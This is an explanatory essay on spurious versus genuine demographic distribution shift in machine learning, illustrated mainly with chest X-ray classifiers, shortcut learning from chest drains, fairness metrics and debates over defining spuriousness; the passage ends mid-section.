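# Spurious and Genuine Distribution Shift Between Demographic Groups in Machine Learning, and What the Difference Means for Fairness Interventions

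## Performance gaps between groups and the data behind them

Machine learning models often predict better for some demographic groups than for others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed this for commercial face recognition systems, which did badly on dark-skinned women. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) call their study foundational in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*. Much of the later evidence comes from medicine. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays. The models wrongly classified sick women as healthy more often than sick men in two of the collections, and sick men more often than sick women in the third. Gaps also appear in newer systems. In *Demographic bias of expert-level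 vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that had learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. For 31 of 48 findings, its rate of missed disease differed between women and men by more than five percentage points.

Most performance gaps between groups stem from some difference in the groups' data. Some differences are spurious, which roughly means that they are accidents of data collection and will not hold where the model is used. Others are genuine, which means that the disease, or whatever else the model is meant to recognise, really does differ between the groups. The distinction matters because a remedy that works well for one kind can be useless or harmful for the other.

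### An invented classifier

A hospital might want a program to read chest X-rays and flag patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. X is the image, Y is the label (1 if the patient has a pneumothorax, 0 if not), and A is the group attribute, here the patient's recorded sex.

The classifier first uses a large network h to turn the image X into a list of numbers, the representation Z = h(X). A small final part g then turns Z into a score R = g(Z) between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the classifier flags the patient, which we write Ŷ = 1. The classifier is not given the patient's sex, but sex can be predicted from the image. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports that networks trained to predict sex from chest X-rays are almost always right.

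The hospital trains its classifier in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM picks the model f, here h followed by g, with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is a number that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The average hides a weighting by group. If L_w is the average loss on women and L_m the average loss on men, ERM minimises

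P(A = w) · L_w + P(A = m) · L_m

so if only a tenth of the training images show women, cutting the men's loss by 0.01 is worth as much as cutting the women's by 0.09. The formula is also indifferent to how the model gets its answers. Any feature of the image that lowers the loss will do, whether it is the edge of the collapsed lung or the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition.

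### Shift between places and shift between groups

Low average error in training is a good guide to later performance only if later patients resemble the earlier ones. When they do not, the model faces distribution shift:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y)

In an example from Ferrante and Echeveste, a diagnostic system performs equally well for both sexes in a children's hospital, and a general hospital then adopts it. Adults have different anatomy and different rates of disease, so the results from the children's hospital don't show that the system will perform equally well for men and women. The mix of demographic groups can also change, which *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey of the field, treats as a separate type of shift.

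The same idea applies inside a single dataset. Women's and men's X-rays form two distributions, and there is a group shift whenever

P(X, Y ∣ A = w) ≠ P(X, Y ∣ A = m)

A model trained mostly on men and used on women is subject to both shifts at once. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the extreme case in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They trained networks on only men or only women, with the same number of cases of each disease in both sets, and tested them on both sexes. The networks performed worse on the sex they had not been trained on. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced set.

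Groups can differ in how common the disease is, in how it looks on the image, or in how doctors label it. In any of these cases, according to *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), an ERM classifier will learn to rely on information about sex. To settle whether it should, Jones and Glocker propose treating every fairness problem as a distribution shift problem. The fairest model, in their framing, is the one that would predict best on a dataset with all the unfair links between group and label removed. Someone who knows the field has to decide which links are unfair, since the training data are not enough to determine this.

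### Measuring the gap

Suppose the hospital tests its classifier on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 100 people in each group have a pneumothorax. The classifier flags 82 of the sick men and 70 of the sick women. It also wrongly flags 90 healthy men and 45 healthy women.

| Measure, within each group | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1) | 82/100 = 0.82 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
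| False positive rate (FPR) | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0) | 90/900 = 0.10 | 45/900 = 0.05 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1) | 82/172 = 0.48 | 70/115 = 0.61 |
| Accuracy | P(Ŷ = Y) | 892/1,000 = 0.892 | 925/1,000 = 0.925 |

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of sick patients the classifier flags. The classifier misses 18 sick men and 30 sick women, and this gap worries the hospital. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients the classifier flags. The positive predictive value is the chance that a flagged patient is sick.

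Researchers often boil accuracy down to worst-group accuracy, the accuracy of whichever group has the lowest:

min over a of P(Ŷ = Y ∣ A = a)

In this example that figure is 0.892, for the men. A team that tracked only this number would try to help the wrong sex. Real models produce similar reversals. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether an X-ray is free of findings. At a fixed threshold, the model wrongly cleared Black patients more often than white patients, but it was also better at recognising Black patients who had no findings.

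All four measures in the table depend on the threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(R_sick > R_healthy) + ½ P(R_sick = R_healthy)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. Two groups can have the same AUROC and still differ in every row of the table. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the invented counts fit an AUROC of about 0.94 for both sexes, with the women's scores simply shifted lower. A single threshold then falls at a different point in each group's score distribution.

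Two groups can have similar AUROC but different error rates, and this seems to be common in practice. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared groups across 117 chest X-ray models built on nine image networks. In four of five datasets, they found no significant sex difference in AUROC for any model they tested. In MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a hospital in Boston, the false positive rate nonetheless differed significantly between the sexes in 93 of the 117 models, and in 102 of the 117 the sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed disease. They warn that a difference too small to reach significance may still exist, and that their test does not identify causes. Not every model fits the pattern. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the network studied performed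 better on men in every dataset. Still, checking AUROC early takes little effort and is worthwhile. If a model ranks patients equally well in both groups, moving the threshold may be enough to change the error rates, whereas a gap in ranking calls for a better model.

### Three fairness criteria

Several formal criteria spell out what it would mean for a classifier to treat groups alike. Three of them recur in the research.

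Demographic parity requires that the classifier flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = m)

The invented classifier flags 11.5% of women and 17.2% of men, so it fails. The criterion takes no account of who is actually sick.

Equalized odds does take account of it. Among the sick, the classifier must flag the same share of women and men, and the same must hold among the healthy:

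P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = w) = P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = m), for y = 0 and y = 1

This amounts to equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The hospital's classifier fails on both.

Calibration by group concerns the scores themselves, before any threshold:

P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

If a model is calibrated for both women and men, 30 in 100 women who score 0.3 should turn out to be sick, and so should 30 in 100 men with that score. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of MedCLIP, a medical model that combines images and text. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.839 for pneumothorax, but their scores were badly overconfident.

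A classifier generally cannot meet all three criteria. Suppose 15% of the men and 5% of the women had the disease. A perfect classifier would flag exactly those patients and so violate demographic parity. Real classifiers make errors, and they tend to violate equalized odds as well. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that when prevalence differs, a model that fits each group well will be calibrated in each but will usually have unequal error rates. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real disparities. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) similarly points out that if a disease looks different in images of two groups, it may not be equally predictable in both. A performance gap is therefore a reason to look for its cause,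 which may or may not be a fault in the model.

### Four causes of the same gap

A shortcut could have produced the 82 and the 70. Suppose the classifier relies on chest drains, so that it catches 90% of collapsed lungs when a drain is visible and 50% when none is. If 80 of the 100 sick men already had a drain, it finds 72 of those and 10 of the other 20, for a total of 82. If only 50 of the 100 sick women had one, it finds 45 of those and 25 of the rest, for a total of 70. Such a model is least useful for patients without a drain, who need it most because patients with one are already being treated.

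The same gap can arise when the classifier relies on a large air pocket instead of a drain. If 80 of the men but only 50 of the women have a pocket big enough to see easily, perhaps because women have their X-rays at an earlier stage, the results are again 82 and 70. In this case, though, the classifier uses the appearance of the disease itself, which differs between the two groups.

Too few training examples from one group could also cause a performance gap. If nine in ten training images showed men, the classifier may have had too few images of female anatomy to learn to detect more than 70 in 100 cases in women.

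The last possible cause is errors in the labels. If the training data recorded many sick women as healthy, the classifier learns to score women low. Jones and Glocker simulated this by mislabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When group membership was easy to detect from the image, as sex is from chest X-rays, accuracy tended to fall, mostly for the mislabelled group. They found no significant fall when it was not easy to detect. Errors in the test labels can also create an apparent gap where none exists. If about 16 of the 100 "sick" women in the hospital's test set were in fact healthy, a classifier that catches 82% of truly sick women would appear to catch only 70%, because it correctly classifies nearly all of those 16 as healthy.

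Studies of pneumothorax detection have considered several explanations for the performance gap between men and women. Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) pointed to scarce data. But Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, found that in one dataset models performed better on men even when trained only on women, and that in another dataset the gap was reversed. To test whether the gaps arose because breast tissue obscures the lungs, they cropped the lower two fifths off every image, but the gaps remained. They also found signs of widespread label errors. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap to chest drains, which were more common in men's images. When they balanced the drains between the sexes in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant.

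### Four remedies, and the cost of choosing wrongly

Proposed remedies fall into four families:

- Removing group information means training the network so that the representation Z carries no trace of A.
- Reweighting means making some training cases count for more in the average, for instance those of sick women.
- Collecting data means going out and getting more images, or better ones, from the group that does worse.
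- Modelling groups separately means giving the classifier A as an input, or fitting a different model or threshold for each group.

Each of these can fail. Buying more images is the most expensive, and sometimes it doesn't help. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and varied a given group's share of it from none to all. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source was almost ten percent lower when the training data included none from that source. A hospital that pays for thousands of extra X-rays of women to fix a drain shortcut could easily find that the model still uses the shortcut.

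The cheaper remedies also carry risks. If pneumothorax really looks different in women, removing all sex-related information may remove what the classifier needs to recognise it. If the women's labels are wrong, giving them more weight amplifies the errors. A separate model for women has fewer training images and can still learn the drain shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) urges practitioners to consider what causes a bias before applying a correction to whichever group is doing badly.

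Some corrections close the gap without helping anyone. The hospital could equalise its true positive rates by randomly discarding 12 of the 82 correct flags it makes per 100 sick men. It would then correctly flag 70 in 100 sick patients in both groups, but no woman would be better off and 12 more sick men would go undiagnosed. Researchers call this levelling down, and Ferrante and Echeveste note that many popular fairness methods produce it in less obvious ways. Missed diagnoses matter because, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out, a patient with a false alarm still sees a doctor who can correct the mistake, while a sick patient whom the software labels healthy drops down the queue and may wait too long for treatment.

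## What makes a difference between groups spurious

Before choosing a remedy, the hospital needs to know whether the difference between its men's and women's X-rays is spurious. Researchers disagree on what "spurious" means. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Machine learning researchers also use the word for correlations that do not hold in new data, that have nothing to do with the task, that no human would rely on, or that do harm.

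These definitions often agree. One well-known pneumonia classifier learned to recognise a metal token that technicians lay on the patient, because the token's position in the image differed between hospitals. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that a critic could fault this model for using something irrelevant, for failing in new hospitals, for not reasoning as a doctor would, or for putting patients at risk. In other cases the definitions disagree, and three of these cases are useful tests.

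### Three test cases

The best-studied case is the chest drain, which is used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked the whole test set and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a pneumothorax can be fatal.

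A higher AUROC on these images does not prove that the model uses the drain, since a lung that needs draining may also be easier to recognise as collapsed. But Olesen and colleagues found that their models gave higher scores to images with drains even when the patient had no pneumothorax. They studied two collections, and the sex difference in drains was not the same in both. In NIH-CXR14, 49.5% of the men with a pneumothorax had a drain, against 42.8% of the women. In CheXpert, another large public collection, the difference was among patients without a pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The exact shares are uncertain because separate labelling efforts have produced quite different counts for NIH-CXR14.

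The second case is sex as a predictor of breast cancer. The disease is far more common in women, and *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) gives this link as an example of one that a model may be justified in using. *No Fair Lunch* notes that the disease also looks different in men and women because breast density differs.

The third case has no demographic groups. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that identifies animals in wildlife photographs. Snow in the background suggests a polar bear and grass suggests a cow, but either animal can appear against an unexpected background. It is harder to judge whether fur colour is spurious, because it depends on both the animal and its habitat. Habitat plays the same role here as sex does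 in the hospital case.

### Five definitions

The causal definition is the oldest. Bell and Wang illustrate it with the tidal range and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Their correlation is spurious because lighting the beach with floodlights would not change the tide. But the brightness of the night still predicts the tidal range fairly well, so a correlation can be spurious in this sense and still be useful for prediction.

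Schrouff and colleagues make the idea exact with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. A causal path follows the arrows all the way from one variable to the other. Any other connecting path is non-causal, for instance

Y ← U → A

where an unobserved factor U influences both the label and the group. Dependence between two variables is purely spurious if it arises only through non-causal paths. In one experiment, Schrouff and colleagues trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, after adding a strip of red or blue noise whose colour correlated with the answer in just this way. The networks were right 94% of the time on data like their training data. Where colour and digit were unrelated, accuracy fell to 72%, and to 38% in the worst group.

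The drain is harder to classify under this definition. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it a non-causal feature, and drains indeed don't cause collapsed lungs. But a collapsed lung leads a doctor to insert a drain, so a causal path runs from the disease to the drain, and the dependence is not purely spurious. A stricter rule, that a feature must cause the disease, would exclude the drain, but it would also exclude the edge of the collapsed lung, because the disease causes everything a radiologist looks for.

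Stability is easier to test. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes spurious correlation as a model's reliance on features that go with the label in the data it learned from but not in the data it will meet. For a feature F, this means roughly

P_train(Y ∣ F) ≠ P_use(Y ∣ F)

Whether a feature seems stable depends on which new data one picks. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) tested pneumothorax classifiers on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, which come from different hospitals, and found that they did better on images with chest drains in both datasets. Someone who tested stability on a second hospital's archive could easily conclude that the drain is a sound feature, but it is useless in an emergency department, where new patients have no drain yet.

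Researchers can also construct test data in which the correlation fails. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain, and test data in which every combination of drain and disease is equally common. This is a good way to expose a model that relies on drains, but it cannot show that the correlation would fail in practice, because the researchers removed it themselves. Bell and Wang complain that authors rarely say which new data they mean. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so the stability definition would make every correlation spurious unless the target data are specified.

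Relevance avoids that problem but needs a clear account of the task. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, count backgrounds, textures and secondary objects as non-essential features. In their formal definition, a spurious attribute does not predict the label and occurs with more than one label, so a model that relies on it will get some examples wrong. They add that such correlations "tend to change" when the data shift, which makes stability part of their account too. The formal definition is too loose to settle much on its own, since most symptoms also occur with more than one disease.

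What counts as relevant can depend on something as arbitrary as the list of labels. Bell and Wang describe a photograph of a person holding up a fish, from ImageNet, a large image collection. The collection has a label for the fish, a tench, but none for an angler, so only the fish is relevant. Relevance can also depend on the task. A drain visible in a scan is irrelevant if the hospital wants to find untreated patients, but it is a good clue if the hospital wants to sort old scans by diagnosis.

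Some researchers instead call a feature spurious if people would not rely on it. They object, for example, to networks that recognise animals by skin texture, because humans go mostly by shape. Bell and Wang reply that human perception varies between cultures, and that many medical systems are meant to outdo doctors. By this standard, a sign of cancer that no doctor had ever noticed would be spurious. The drain might not be, since a radiologist who sees one will suspect that a colleague has already found something.

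Harmfulness can conflict with all the other definitions. Minority groups receive a lot of online abuse, so mentions of those groups correlate with abusive text. Bell and Wang call this correlation true and stable, but a filter that uses it will also block innocent posts in which people mention being gay or lesbian. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, provides an example of the opposite conflict. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) names gender as the spurious feature when a model predicts whether someone is blond, because the collection contains very few blond men. Bell and Wang report that women make up 95% of its blond people, but they doubt that using this correlation does much harm.

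Applied to the three cases, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Spurious if the link… | Chest drain | Sex and breast cancer | Fur colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| arises only through non-causal paths | No | No | No |
| fails in new data | Yes in an emergency department, perhaps not in another archive | Rarely | Only if habitats change |
| is irrelevant to the task | Yes for finding untreated patients | No for estimating risk, arguably yes for judging a tissue sample | No |
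| is one a human would not use | Arguably no | No | No |
| does harm | Yes | Possibly, to men with the disease | Rarely |

### Which definitions researchers use

Bell and Wang studied which of these ideas researchers have in mind. They searched an academic database for papers that mention spurious correlations, spurious features or shortcuts, and found 713. They read 65 papers closely and drew up four "frames", or reasons for objecting to a correlation, then applied them to the rest. After they dropped irrelevant and low-quality papers, 287 remained.

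| Reason for objecting to the correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a paper could fall under several headings. The two authors based them on their interpretation of sometimes casual remarks, and a search for these terms could miss causal research that uses the term "confounding" instead. The 4% may therefore be too low for the field as a whole. Even so, two papers that both report removing a spurious correlation may have removed different things. For example, a team that cares about harm would remove the link between minority groups and abuse from its filter, but a team that cares about generalisation could leave it in.

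### Features that depend on both label and group

Part of the trouble is that a single feature can carry two sorts of information. Schrouff and colleagues assume that an input X consists of three parts:

- X_Y has causal paths to or from the label but none to or from the group. In the wildlife photographs, these are the pixels that show the animal.
- X_A has causal paths to or from the group but none to or from the label. This is the landscape.
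- X_YA has causal paths to or from both, and Schrouff and colleagues call it entangled. This is the colour of the fur.

If the link between group and label is purely spurious, a model can safely ignore X_A and should use X_Y. Someone who knows the subject may be able to sort a spreadsheet's columns into these parts, but in an image the parts are mixed together in the same pixels, and an algorithm has to separate them.

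The entangled part causes difficulty even when everyone knows exactly how it works. In another version of the digit experiment, Schrouff and colleagues set the colour of the noise by the rule

colour = Y OR A

with both variables equal to 0 or 1. The colour is 0 only when the label and the group are both 0. Within group 0, then, the colour gives the label perfectly. Within group 1 the colour is always 1 and reveals nothing. A model that ignores the colour throws away a perfect clue for one group. A model that trusts it in both groups will misjudge every example in group 1 whose label is 0. The best model uses the colour in group 0 and the shape of the digit in group 1, and for that it has to know the group.

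So calling the colour either spurious or not spurious would be wrong for one of the groups. Breast tumours pose a milder version of the same problem. How a tumour looks on a scan depends on the tumour and on the density of the tissue around it, which differs between the sexes. Removing the influence of sex from such an image would also change how the tumour looks. For features like this, it is more useful to ask whether the relation between group, feature and label will last.

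### Whether the link will persist

According to a rule of thumb in *No Fair Lunch*, a model probably should not learn a link between group and label that would disappear in an unbiased deployment setting. The link between age and Alzheimer's disease would remain, because the disease is more common in older people wherever a hospital uses a model to read brain scans. In a collection of skin photographs, however, race might correlate with biopsy results because some groups have worse access to dermatologists, so only some of their patients enter the data. With equal access, that correlation should disappear.

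This criterion handles the test cases better than the causal definition does. The link between drains and collapsed lungs would not persist in an emergency department that sees patients before treatment, but the link between sex and breast cancer would. Fur colour should remain predictive for images from a camera in the same region, though perhaps not for those from a camera on another continent.

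The weak point is the word "unbiased", because *No Fair Lunch* allows the unbiased setting to be hypothetical. A model may be used in a city where access to dermatologists remains unequal for decades. The correlation would persist there, though it would vanish in a fairer city. The same ambiguity affects the abuse filter, since minority groups really do receive abuse today, and image generators that draw nurses as women, since most nurses are women. If the setting is the real place of use, the criterion gives a forecast that later data can refute, but if it is an ideal one, the criterion gives a moral judgement about which differences ought to exist. It seems better to keep the two apart, because a developer can be right about one and wrong about the other.

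### When the group attribute really matters

Brown and colleagues treat the group attribute's influence on a model's predictions as the sum of biological effects, which may improve the predictions, and shortcut learning, which may do harm. Tests for shortcuts have often assumed instead that all of this influence is spurious. Brown and colleagues redefine shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that changes fairness without considerably improving performance, where the user sets the standard for "considerably." This definition covers the trained model's behavior as well as its data. It also led them to a test that varies how much a network encodes the attribute and checks whether fairness changes.

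Breast cancer shows why a real biological cause can still produce a shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 women and 1 in 10,000 men who come for a scan have the disease, and that a certain shadow is 200 times as likely with cancer as without it, in both sexes. Bayes' rule gives

odds of cancer given the shadow = odds before the scan × 200

A woman with the shadow has odds of 200 to 99, or a 67% chance of cancer. A man with the same shadow has odds of 200 to 9,999, or about 2%. A model that gives these figures is using sex correctly, even though a threshold of 50% would flag the woman and clear the man. If the training data included so few sick men that the model gave him 0.1%, it would be relying too much on his sex and too little on the shadow. Brown and colleagues call this kind of overweighting "stereotyping" and warn that shortcuts are likely to increase errors on unusual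 patients, such as men with breast cancer.

Their definition still leaves the user to decide how much improvement counts as considerable and which data to measure it on. When Brown and colleagues altered their chest X-ray data so that patients with fluid around the lungs were on average 11 years older than the rest, AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.901 and fairness became much worse. Age had become a better clue, so the shortcut improved performance on data with the same distortion. As with the persistence criterion, judging whether the improvement is real requires data that resemble those from the place where the model will be used.

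Brown and colleagues treat race differently from age. They regard race as a social construct and therefore close to a spurious correlation, so they think any use of it in a diagnosis is likely to be a shortcut. But a socially constructed category can still have lasting links to health, for instance through poverty or poor access to care. Whether such links exist needs to be established with separate evidence.

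### Whether a group can be separated from its correlates

A deeper objection applies to every definition that treats a group as one variable and its correlates as others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that some features that researchers describe as effects of belonging to a group are part of what the group is.

They start from a well-known case of possible discrimination. In the 1970s, graduate programmes at Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments that turned most people away. Researchers usually draw this as a causal graph in which sex influences the choice of department and both influence admission:

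sex → department → admission, and sex → admission

Such a graph assumes modularity, which means that any of these mechanisms could be changed without changing the others. It must therefore make sense to alter the link between sex and choice of department while sex itself stays the same.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with religion. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, although a graph could show them as effects of being Catholic. If every Catholic gave them up, the result would be a different religion, and no one could learn from it what Catholicism does "on its own". Similarly, they argue, people's view of mathematics as a male subject is part of what sex means as a social status.

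A further example is meant to show why this matters for fairness. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational and perhaps unkind, but this is not discrimination in the usual sense, because earlobes make no difference to how society treats anyone. If people with attached earlobes were routinely steered away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discrimination. The social pattern makes the trait a category that matters, so an analysis that removes the pattern also removes the reason for concern.

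If this is right, the causal definition of spuriousness has a problem when applied to social groups. If race and sex do not exist apart from their social correlates, a causal graph cannot separate what group membership causes from what is merely correlated with it.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that experiments can detect discrimination without changing anyone's race. In a famous study, researchers sent employers similar CVs under names that people read as black or white, and the names affected how many applicants got a call back. The researchers changed only a signal of race. Weinberger argues that this method is compatible with the view that race is socially constructed, because what counts as a signal of race is itself a social question.

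In a later article, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann examine the related proposal that the real cause is the employer's perception of race. Weinberger thinks this proposal is incomplete, because an employer's perception today can't explain why earlier discrimination left an applicant with fewer qualifications.

Swapping signals also has limits. *Modeling discrimination* describes how hard it is to hold the rest of a CV constant when it lists Barnard, a women's college, because the college may itself be part of what gender means. It also quotes an acknowledgement, from an audit of language models, that a change in the model's perception of race alone is hard to define. Weinberger focuses on cases where someone detects a person's race, and grants that indirect proxies and wider social patterns are more complicated.

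The reply seems to work for a narrow purpose, since one can change a name and see whether the decision changes. But the causal definition can classify every correlate of a group only if race or sex can be separated from everything social, and changing a name does not show that it can. The objection is much weaker for anatomy. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann themselves distinguish physical sex features from sex as a social status, and dense tissue changes a scan regardless of what being a woman means socially.

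The objection does count against reading the persistence criterion as a question about imagined worlds. In a world where race had no connection with access to care, race might be a different thing, and it is hard to say what else would change. A forecast about the place where the model will actually be used avoids this problem, because it requires only that the data record each person's group.

### Working definitions

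The most workable definitions combine relevance with stability. A shortcut feature is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the task is about. With that in hand:

- A spurious shift is a group shift that affects predictions only through shortcut features and is not expected to hold where the model will be used.
- A genuine shift is a non-spurious group shift in which the task-relevant features, or their relation to the label, differ between groups.

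Whether a shift is spurious or genuine depends on the stated task and place of use. If a hospital wants to find untreated patients, and men's and women's images differ only in how often they show a drain, the shift is spurious. Differences between men and women in how common breast cancer is and how it looks are genuine. A dataset can easily contain both kinds of shift, for instance if the women in it have fewer drains and smaller air pockets.

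Some shifts fit neither definition. In an archive where nearly every patient has already had treatment, a difference in drains might persist for as long as anyone uses the model, but the drain is still a shortcut if the task is to recognise the disease itself. A genuine shift can also be temporary or unjust. If women's air pockets are smaller only because local doctors refer women for X-rays earlier, the shift is genuine because the pocket is part of the disease, but a new referral policy could end it within a year. Whether a model should act on such a difference is a separate question about fairness.

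## How groups' data can differ, and what statistics can separate

Whether a group shift is spurious depends partly on where the model will be used, and a dataset contains no record of that. It does show what form the difference takes. The distribution of inputs and labels within a group factorises in two ways:

P(X, Y ∣ A) = P(X ∣ A) · P(Y ∣ X, A)

P(X, Y ∣ A) = P(Y ∣ A) · P(X ∣ Y, A)

On the first line, groups can differ in their inputs or in what a given input implies about the label. On the second, they can differ in how common each label is or in the inputs that occur with a given label. Researchers name each type of shift after the factor that changes.

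### Types of group shift

Which line is more natural depends on whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. If so, the image causes the label. Editing a photograph of a mole could change a dermatologist's verdict that it looks suspicious, but it would not change a biopsy result. Predicting the verdict is therefore a causal task, and predicting the biopsy result is an anticausal one. Some labels are hard to classify. For example, a label taken from a radiologist's report seems to come from the image, but the radiologist may also have seen blood tests.

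Pfohl and colleagues define two basic shifts for each direction and express them as conditional independences. The notation Y ⊥ A ∣ X means that once X is known, the group A adds no information about Y.

- Covariate shift: the groups have different inputs, but the same input implies the same thing in both, so Y ⊥ A ∣ X. A model that predicts high income from census records faces this shift if one group has more degrees but equally qualified people in both groups earn the same.
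- Outcome shift: the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, X ⊥ A, but P(Y ∣ X) differs. This happens if both groups have the same qualifications and employers pay one of them less.
- Prevalence shift: the label is more common in one group but looks the same in both, so X ⊥ A ∣ Y. Alzheimer's disease in older and younger patients would be an example if affected brains looked alike at every age.
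- Presentation shift: P(X ∣ Y) differs between the groups. In its pure form the label is equally common in both, Y ⊥ A. Tumours in denser and less dense breast tissue are an example, if one sets aside how common they are.

Covariate and outcome shift occur in causal tasks, while prevalence and presentation shift occur in anticausal ones. Real datasets usually contain more than one of these shifts. For example, breast cancer data from men and women differ by both a large prevalence shift and a presentation shift.

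Let D be the patient's true condition and Y the recorded label. If labellers apply the same standard to everyone, then Y ⊥ A ∣ D. Annotation shift occurs when this independence fails. *No Fair Lunch* gives the example of software that extracts X-ray labels from written reports and works better in one language than another, so patients in some places get worse labels. No calculation on X, Y and A can check the independence directly, because nobody observes D.

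In the definition of a genuine shift, "label" has to mean the condition itself rather than the recorded label. Wrong labels also change how the task-relevant features relate to the recorded label, so a difference caused only by labelling errors could otherwise count as a genuine shift.

Selection bias concerns which cases enter the dataset, marked K = 1. A model that predicts as well as possible from X among those cases will also do so for everyone else if K ⊥ Y ∣ X, meaning that among cases with the same input, entry doesn't depend on the label. A skin clinic's archive breaks this condition if people with a harmless mole and people with a cancer that looks just like it are not equally likely to reach the clinic.

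### What the best possible predictor achieves

Pfohl and colleagues test whether a performance gap between groups shows that a model could be better. They consider the best possible model, one with unlimited data. Its score is the true probability of the label given its inputs, either P(Y = 1 ∣ X) or, if it is group-aware, P(Y = 1 ∣ X, A). They then work out which fairness criteria this model meets.

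In a hypothetical case, a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in both groups, because the disease looks the same in both. The disease is twice as common in group 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sick patients flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Positive predictive value | 160/240 = 67% | 80/170 = 47% |

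An auditor finds no gap between the two groups in sensitivity but a gap of 20 percentage points in positive predictive value, even though the classifier treats every image the same way and the disease looks identical in both groups.

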